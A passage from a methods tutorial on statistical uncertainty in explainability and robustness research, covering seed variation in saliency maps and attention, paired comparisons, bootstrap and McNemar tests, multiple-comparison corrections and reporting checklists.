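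This partial correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another. It changed little when Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks with different seeds, although they accept that individual maps can vary with the seed. As they added more blond men and non-blond women to the training data, the correlation fell, as it should, and eventually became negative.

They attribute the stability to the blocks, which smooth out noise in single pixels, and to the ranks, which remove differences in scale. Taking the median over images also helps, but it doesn't reduce a seed effect common to all images. Victor's saliency scores were also averaged over all the training samples, but they still changed completely with the seed because the initial weights affected every sample.

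Achara's team report the seed comparison only for face photographs, and all their networks started from pretrained ImageNet weights, as did the stable Colon networks above. The shortcut was also very strong. Correlations might be less stable with a weaker shortcut or with networks trained from scratch. Changing the architecture can matter even when changing the seed doesn't. On chest X-rays, one type of network seemed to use cues spread across the image, while another seemed to use more localized ones.

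### Reseeding as a yardstick for manipulation

Seed variation also helps us judge whether a deliberate change to an explanation is large. The best-known example concerns attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each word of a text. Jain and Wallace found that they could change these weights drastically while hardly changing the model's prediction, and concluded that attention is not an explanation.

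Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had measured how much attention varies anyway. They trained eight more networks with different seeds and measured how far each one's attention was from the original's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m), where m = (a + b)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is calculated from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two sets of attention weights differ. It is 0 when they are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.693. On sentences from film reviews, attention stayed surprisingly similar across random seeds, so a large divergence would be unusual for that data. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, attention varied so much with the seed that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked much less unusual.

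Eight reseeded networks allow only a rough comparison. Even if the altered weights are further from the original than those of all eight, the p-value can't be lower than 1/9, or about 0.11. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reseeded networks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had a second objection. Jain and Wallace altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any one network would produce them all. To find out whether such a network exists, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new ones to minimise

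difference in predictions − λ × KL(new attention ‖ original attention)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. To test whether the altered attention still marked useful words, they gave it as fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. They compared the result with those from the original attention and from equal weights for all words. The table gives their results for λ = 0.001 as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1.

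| Dataset | JSD from original attention | F1 of the altered network | F1 of simple network, original attention | F1 of simple network, altered attention | F1 of simple network, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anemia records | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
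| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

On IMDb, the altered network predicted as well as the original (F1 of 0.902), although its attention was close to the maximum possible distance from the original's. Networks with similar predictions can therefore have very different attention, at least when someone trains them to. When Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to zero, so that training rewarded only matching predictions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two networks' attention was only 0.04 to 0.10.

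The altered attention was a poor guide for the simpler network on three of the four datasets, and on both sets of film reviews it was worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention contains real information about which words matter. But the altered attention can still correctly describe the altered network, which may get its information about the important words in some other way.

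A wide spread across seeds doesn't show that an explanation is reliable either. The manipulated weights for the diabetes records look less unusual only because attention on those records was already unstable. Comparing them with the spread across seeds shows whether the manipulation changed the weights more than retraining would have, but it gives no added reason to trust the original weights as a dependable explanation of those records.

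### Explaining a network or explaining the data

Whether this variation is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish between *an* explanation and *the* explanation, and argue that finding a second one doesn't make the first false. If two networks work differently, their maps should differ, because the same map would be wrong about at least one of them.

Suppose two blood tests, A and B, always give the same result, and both predict a disease. One network uses only A and another uses only B. For a patient with a result of 0.8 on both tests, gradient × input gives 0.8 to A and 0 to B for the first network, and the reverse for the second. Both maps are correct, and the difference between them is useful because only the second network will make mistakes if the equipment for test B fails. But a doctor who concluded from the first map that B is irrelevant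 to the disease would be wrong.

A saliency metric wouldn't reveal the difference. Replacing the highest-scored test with 0 makes the output fall from 0.8 to 0 in both networks, so both maps have the same deletion score. The SD across the two seeds is therefore zero, although the maps have no important feature in common. A small seed SD means that the maps are about equally good, but they can still disagree about which features matter.

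Researchers call a group of different but equally good models a Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as all models of a given kind whose training loss is below a threshold. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that other definitions use the loss on new data, which seems more relevant to a user. In an example from *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20 across models with nearly identical accuracy. The paper warns business researchers that even a very accurate model may be only one of many ways to predict the outcome.

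In earlier drafts of the paper, Victor took the saliency scores as evidence that protein measurements mattered more than gene activity in heat-stressed corals. Victor has since withdrawn that interpretation because the scores mostly reflected the model's initial weights.

Retraining can also help identify biases in the saliency method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used ten language models fine-tuned with different seeds to examine whether methods favour certain words or positions in a text. A preference that appears with only one seed probably comes from that training run. A preference that appears with all ten seeds but only one saliency method more likely comes from the method.

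Comparisons between methods may need several networks for the same reason. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of saliency methods by how strongly they disagree and found that the rankings were very different across many models. A study that uses only one network, such as Tomsett and colleagues' study, can't detect this variation.

### The SD that each claim needs

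*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the sources of variation by repeating the analysis in controlled ways. It varies the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then varies the explainer's background examples with the trained model fixed, and also looks at the variation from all sources together. The right choice for a results table depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to vary | Relevant SD |
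|---|---|---|
| This network relied on feature A for this input | The explainer's own seed | SD of A's score across repeated explanations of the same network |
| Networks trained this way rely on A for this input | The training seed | SD of A's score across networks, for that input |
| Networks trained this way rely on A in general | The training seed, with many inputs | SD across networks of A's average score |
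| A is important in the data | The training seed, the training sample and the type of model | SD of A's average score across all of these |

For a plain gradient map, the SD in the first row is always zero, even if every retrained network would give a different map.

A claim about the data requires a small SD in the last row, but a small SD doesn't prove the claim. In the example of the two blood tests, every network might rely on A only because the laboratory reports it on a larger scale, which makes it easier to learn from. The SD would then be close to zero however many networks the researcher trained, even though B predicts the disease just as well.

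## Comparing methods and reporting uncertainty

Whether two methods' ± ranges overlap is a poor guide to which method is better, though many readers of results tables rely on it. Each ± describes one method, and the comparison depends on the difference between the two.

### Overlapping ranges and paired differences

Suppose a researcher scores two saliency methods on the same five images, with high scores being good:

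| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 ± 0.32 |
| Method B | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 ± 0.32 |
| A − B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 ± 0.007 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, but A scores higher on every image by nearly the same amount. The SE of the mean difference is 0.007/√5 = 0.003, which gives a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.059. Treating the scores as coming from ten different images would give an SE of 0.20 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.52.

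How much pairing helps depends on the correlation r between the two methods' scores:

SD(A − B)² = SD(A)² + SD(B)² − 2r × SD(A) × SD(B)

Here r is 0.9998. If the SDs are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the mean difference by 1 − r. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the average correlation between saliency methods was 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, so pairing would reduce the variance as much as testing three times as many images. For the faithfulness correlation metric, the average was below 0.2, so pairing would help very little.

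Ranges that don't overlap can also mislead. If the ± is an SE from three independent runs per method and the two ranges just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.23.

Pairing can also work with training seeds. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, trained image classifiers that process several crops of a picture in turn. Four of their models matter here:

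- The basic model uses crops of a fixed size.
- The detail model adjusts the crop size and adds a sharper view of each crop's centre.
- The blur model is the detail model with blurred crop edges.
- The early-exit model is a blur model with further training, so that it can stop after fewer crops.

On photographs of dog breeds, three seeds gave 92.331 ± 0.107% for the blur model and 92.514 ± 0.155% for the early-exit model. These ranges overlap, but the difference between runs paired by seed was 0.183 ± 0.059 points, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.33. Without pairing, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.48. Each early-exit model presumably started from the blur model with the same seed, so a seed that raised one model's score would tend to raise the other's. The early-exit model's extra training might explain the gain just as well as its ability to stop early.

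### Failing to find a difference

Li and colleagues also trained three of the models with three seeds each on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of everyday objects:

| Comparison | Mean difference (points) | 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blur model minus detail model | 0.100 | −0.622 to 0.822 |
| Early-exit model minus blur model | −0.133 | −1.168 to 0.901 |
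| Early-exit model minus detail model | −0.033 | −1.786 to 1.719 |

All three intervals include zero, but as Li and colleagues say, this doesn't show that the models perform equally well. The blur model could be 0.6 points worse than the detail model or 0.8 points better, while the largest lead in the paper's main comparison is only 0.635 points. In earlier single runs of the two models, on a different number of graphics cards, the detail model was 0.767 points ahead.

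To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher must first choose the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, uses a 90% interval. For the blur and detail models, this interval runs from −0.39 to 0.59, so the three seeds support equality only to within about 0.6 points.

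Pairing can also widen the interval. In the last row of the table, the paired interval is twice as wide as an unpaired one would be, because the seeds that did well for one model tended to do badly for the other. With three seeds, this may be chance. Two training runs with the same seed number have something in common only if the seed fixes the same choices in both, such as the order of the data. A researcher should decide whether to pair based on what the seed fixes, before seeing which interval is narrower.

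### Which interval or test to use

| Data | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from a few seeds | Paired t interval | Assumes roughly normal differences |
| At least six differences, with outliers | Signed-rank test | Doesn't test the mean |
| Hundreds of images or more, one network per method | Bootstrap over images | Leaves out variation between trainings |
| Ten or more seeds, all tested on the same images | Bootstrap over seeds and images | Understates the seed term if seeds are few |

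The paired t interval is the ordinary t interval applied to the differences. It is usually the best choice for three to ten seeds, since the other methods need more data.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. An extreme value counts only as the highest rank, so it can't dominate the result. With n pairs, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs. The five images above therefore can't reach significance with this test, although a paired t test gives p = 0.0001.

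The two tests can also give opposite results. If a method scores 0.15 higher than its rival on four images out of five and 0.85 lower on the fifth, its mean is lower, but its positive ranks have a larger sum than its negative ones. Which result matters depends on whether a user cares more about the typical image or about rare, severe failures.

To bootstrap over images, the researcher samples images from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, keeping both methods' scores for each image together. The researcher then computes the mean difference between the methods. After repeating both steps thousands of times, the researcher takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the mean differences as a 95% interval. The same procedure works for medians, rankings and other quantities that have no simple formula for the standard error.

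The percentile bootstrap works badly with very few values. If a researcher bootstraps three seeds, one resample in 27 (about 3.7%) consists of the lowest value three times. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it always runs from the lowest value to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, all three values fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so this interval covers the mean only 75% of the time.

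Robust accuracy needs one more test, McNemar's, because each image is either right or wrong. The test uses only the images on which exactly one of the two networks is right, and checks whether they split between the networks as fair coin tosses would. On the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured accuracies of 82.260% for the detail model and 82.048% for the early-exit model, a difference of 106 images. McNemar's test gave p = 0.032, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 0.020 to 0.404 points. The interval's width implies an SE of 0.10 points and about 2,400 images on which exactly one model was right. Without pairing, the SE would have been 0.24 points. Li and colleagues point out that this analysis accounts for the choice of images but not for new training runs.

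A bootstrap over seeds and images accounts for variance from both. It redraws the seeds and images separately, averages the scores for the resulting seed-image pairs, and repeats. To compare saliency methods on the same networks, the researcher uses the same redrawn seeds for every method. To compare training methods with unrelated seeds, the researcher redraws the seeds separately for each method but uses the same redrawn images for both. The bootstrap underestimates the seed variance by a factor of roughly (S − 1)/S for S seeds, which is two thirds with three seeds and nine tenths with ten. With few seeds, it is safer to estimate the variance terms separately, as in the additive model.

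### Three thousand values that are not independent

If a researcher trains a network with three seeds and tests each trained model on 1,000 images, using n = 3,000 in the formula for the standard error is a mistake that biologists call pseudo-replication, because scores from the same model are not independent samples of the training process.

Suppose a new training method beats an old one by 2 points of robust accuracy. The researcher has three networks of each kind and calculates the difference for each pair of networks on each image. Suppose also that the variances of these differences, on a scale where 1 is 100 points, are 0.0004 between seeds, 0.04 between images and 0.05 for the interaction. The two calculations give:

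SE with n = 3,000: √(0.0904/3,000) = 0.0055

SE from the additive model: √(0.0004/3 + 0.04/1,000 + 0.05/3,000) = 0.0138

The gain is 1.45 standard errors, well short of significance even before allowing for the small number of seeds. Treating the 3,000 values as independent wrongly gives 3.6 standard errors, which looks conclusive. The values provide only as much precision as about 480 independent ones, and with three seeds that number could never exceed 680, however many images the researcher tested. Seed variance sets this limit, although it is less than half a percent of the total variance.

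The same problem arises when several scores come from one test item. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted single steps in language models' written reasoning and measured how far the models' confidence in the right answer fell. They used 100 problems per task and up to five corrupted versions of each. Versions of the same problem are likely to give similar results, so a bootstrap should redraw problems with all their versions. Ye and colleagues report bootstrap intervals but don't state whether they redrew problems or individual versions.

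For one model, the average fall was 96.1% on arithmetic, with an interval from 72 to 119, and 84.3% on logic, with an interval from 82 to 86. The arithmetic interval is about 12 times as wide, but the main table gives only the two averages, so readers can't see this difference in uncertainty.

### Which sources of variation to randomise

A set of runs can only reveal variation that the researcher allowed to happen. If ten runs share the same split of the data and the same tuned settings, the effect of those choices is the same in all ten and doesn't average out. With σ² for the total variance and ρ for the share of it that comes from choices held fixed,

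variance of the mean over k runs = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If ρ is 0.3, even an unlimited number of runs is worth only 1/0.3, or about three, fully independent ones.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible at once, including the data split, the initial weights and the order of the data. Ideally, the hyperparameters would also be tuned again for every run, but this usually takes too much computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and randomising everything else comes close to the ideal with about a fiftieth of the computation. The data split often mattered more than the initial weights, which are all that many papers vary.

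Changing one source of variation at a time helps show where the spread comes from, but a claim about a training method requires varying all the sources together. Many robustness benchmarks have a fixed test set, so researchers can't easily redraw the split. They can at least bootstrap the test images and vary everything in training that a future user would also vary.

Bouthillier's team also suggest reporting how often one method beats the other when each is run once, and treat 75% as a reasonable threshold for a meaningful improvement. If the differences are normally distributed, reaching 75% requires a mean difference of 0.67 SDs. The blur model's lead on ImageNet-R was 0.100 points with an SD of 0.29, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time.

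### Choosing the seed, the epoch or ε afterwards

All these intervals assume that the researcher decided what to measure before seeing the results. If someone runs a new method with five seeds, keeps the best result and compares it with a single run of an older method, the new method will score 1.2 SDs higher on average even if the two are identical.

Choosing the best epoch is less conspicuous. Li and colleagues selected each network at the epoch where it did best on the same images they used to report its accuracy. To their credit, they also give the accuracy at the final epoch. For ImageNet:

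| Model | Best epoch (%) | Final epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 82.282 | 80.896 |
| Early-exit | 82.124 | 81.946 |
| Basic | 82.116 | 81.280 |

The detail model ranks first when models are compared by their best epoch and last when they are compared by their final one. Its drop of 1.4 points is far too large to be sampling error, so the model did get worse during training, and stopping early was probably sensible. But comparing best epochs gave the detail model more chances at a high score, because it had 50 epochs to choose from and the early-exit model had 15. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting the epoch on separate validation images or by fixing it in advance.

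Researchers can make the same kind of choice with the perturbation size ε. When two networks swap ranks as ε increases, as in the comparison by Bosman and colleagues, researchers can make either one look better by reporting accuracy at only one ε. They should name the main ε beforehand, ideally the one that earlier papers used, and show the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

### Many comparisons at once

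If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them in 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. A table of ten methods allows 45 pairwise comparisons.

Holm's correction is simple and makes no assumption about how the tests are related. The researcher multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. Li and colleagues made two comparisons with the early-exit model on ImageNet, so their p-value of 0.0319 became 0.0638 and was no longer significant.

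The correction also affects their comparison of the early-exit and blur models on five smaller datasets. Paired t tests on the means and SDs they report give:

| Dataset | Mean lead of early-exit model (points) | SD over three seeds | p | p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.443 | 0.020 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft | 0.560 | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Cars | 1.343 | 0.327 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
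| Dogs | 0.183 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Pets | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Four of the leads are significant before the correction and two after it. The largest lead, on cars, is not one of the two. The result for birds depends on a very small SD estimated from only three values, and the true SD could be six times as large. It helps for a paper to name one main comparison in advance, because that comparison then doesn't have to be corrected for the others.

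### What to report

A reader can judge most claims from a results table if it comes with the following:

1. What the ± runs over and how many there were, for example "SD over 5 training seeds". The same scores can produce several very different numbers.
2. The SD and the confidence interval, separately. They answer different questions.
3. Every run, if there are five or fewer. Five numbers take up little more space than a mean and an SD, and a collapsed run is obvious among them.
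4. The distribution of scores over the images, and the share of images on which the map does worse than a random order of pixels. A good average can hide many failures.
5. The baseline value that replaces removed pixels, and the settings and seed of the saliency method. The baseline value alone can reverse a ranking.
6. How often the ranking stays the same when the researcher redraws the images and the seeds. Small changes in the averages can swap methods that are close together.
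7. For attacks, the number of restarts and the worst result for each image, since an attacker needs only one success.

When two saliency methods disagree, several things need checking before concluding that one is better. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baseline values, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a slower, more exact run. The disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

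Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, show how to report the stability of a ranking. They compared saliency maps with areas that experts had marked in medical scans, representing each area as the full region, its boundary, a box around it or a single point. For each saliency method, they ranked these four forms by how well the maps matched them. They then resampled the scans 1,000 times and counted how often each of the top two forms stayed in the top two.

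These selection frequencies were between 0.96 and 1 with 1,000 brain scans, but went down to 0.65 with 50 chest scans. A form picked at random would be in the top two half the time, so 0.65 is weak evidence. The paper's statement that the results are consistent across resamples therefore seems too strong for the chest scans. The instability may be harmless, because the competing forms had very close scores.

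A high selection frequency reflects only the variation that comes from what the researcher redrew. Switching from metrics that use the whole map to metrics that use only its strongest pixels changed the top-ranked form for one of the four saliency methods on the brain scans and for three on the chest scans. Redrawing the scans can't measure the effect of that switch, or of using another trained network, since Karagoz and colleagues trained one for each dataset.

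### A model row

Suppose a paper tests the saliency method SmoothGrad on adversarially trained networks and prints both its deletion score and the networks' robust accuracy. An invented row that follows the list could contain:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Lead over a random pixel order in deletion AUC; removed pixels replaced with the dataset mean |
| Mean, with 95% interval over seeds | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) |
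| Each of 5 training seeds | 0.11, 0.13, 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 |
| SD over the 5 seeds | 0.016 |
| SD over 1,000 images, after averaging over seeds | 0.20 |
| Median and middle half of the images | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.24) |
| Images worse than a random order | 27% |
| Saliency method | 50 noisy copies, seed 0; a new seed changes an image's score by 0.02 (SD) |
| Paired lead over gradient × input | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
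| Ranking | First of 4 methods with all 5 seeds and in 97% of image resamples |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | 50.4%, worst of 10 restarts for each image; 51.3% with one start |

An ordinary table would report the saliency score only as "0.12 ± 0.20" or "0.12 ± 0.016". The longer version shows that SmoothGrad is reliably better than its competitor on average, but that more than a quarter of its maps are worse than a random ordering.

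This is too much for every row of a large table, so the main table could contain the mean, its interval and the paired lead, with the rest in an appendix. The researcher can also publish a file with one score for every seed, image and method. For four methods, five seeds and 1,000 images, the file would hold 20,000 numbers, and readers could use it to make any paired comparison, including ones the paper left out.

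### When training is too expensive to repeat

The obvious objection to repeating training runs is the amount of compute required. Li and colleagues estimate that training the detail model once on ImageNet took 210 GPU-hours, so ten seeds for each of two such models would take 4,200 GPU-hours. They trained each model only once on ImageNet and used repeated seeds on the smaller datasets.

A pilot with three seeds gives a rough idea of where more computing would help. In the example of the 2-point gain, suppose that training a network takes 200 GPU-hours and attacking 1,000 images takes one:

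| Plan | Extra GPU-hours | SE of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds per method, 1,000 images | 0 | 1.38 |
| 3 seeds per method, 10,000 images | 54 | 1.18 |
| 6 seeds per method, 1,000 images | 1,206 | 1.07 |
| 6 seeds per method, 10,000 images | 1,314 | 0.85 |

The extra images reduce the variance about 15 times as much per GPU-hour as the extra seeds, so the researcher should use the full test set first. After that, only more seeds reduce the variance much. For certified robustness, it may be better to add seeds first, because proofs can take longer than training a small network.

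The division of runs between methods also affects the uncertainty of a comparison. With six runs in total, five for the new method and one for its competitor give an SE of 1.10 SDs for the difference, while three for each give 0.82. In a paper with many methods, those that trail by many SDs can have few repeats, and the new method and its strongest competitor should have the most. These repeats should include settings where the new method won and settings where its competitor did, because RepNoise's single-seed lead over BECON disappeared with new seeds.

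The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the gain. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level requires about 17 seeds per method if the gain equals one SD, six if it is two SDs and four if it is three. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points between the blur and detail models on ImageNet-R would take nearly 70 paired seeds. That difference is three of the 3,000 test images, so few researchers would consider the extra runs worthwhile. It is more useful to report that the experiment can't distinguish the two models.

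Researchers should fix the number of seeds before starting, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant produces false positives in the same way as choosing the best ε does. A researcher who can do only one run can still report an interval over images for that network.

### Checklists and evaluation cards

Several proposals from 2026 would standardise what researchers report, but none covers the whole list above. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose the XAI Evaluation Card, a form for people who introduce a new metric for explanations. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that few metrics came with any analysis of sensitivity or stability when first published. The card has fields for both, as well as for the metric's assumptions and known failures, but not for the spread of the scores or the number of images. In their completed card for deletion, they describe the score as highly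 sensitive to the baseline value but don't quantify the effect. The card omits these details partly because it describes a metric rather than a result, but evidence of stability is hard to judge without a sample size.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency methods and similar techniques includes the baseline value, the random seeds, the number of samples and estimates of variance, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. The seeds and samples are those used by the explanation method, not those used in training. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem. Their example of a completed checklist gives an insertion AUC of 0.74 without an interval or the number of images, so a study could follow the example closely and still leave readers unable to compare two methods.

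*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects published results for AI models, about 102,000 so far, and flags missing information such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At least one of these basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Error bars from a single laboratory would not include this variation between organisations.

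Conference rules probably have more influence than voluntary forms, because authors have to follow them to submit. The NeurIPS checklist's rule on error bars already covers part of the first item on the list, but the checklist doesn't cover details specific to saliency metrics, such as the baseline value. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding their card to such checklists, starting with workshops, and asking reviewers to check that authors have filled in the main fields. Two more lines on the card could record the number of seeds and images, and the paired difference from the strongest competitor.
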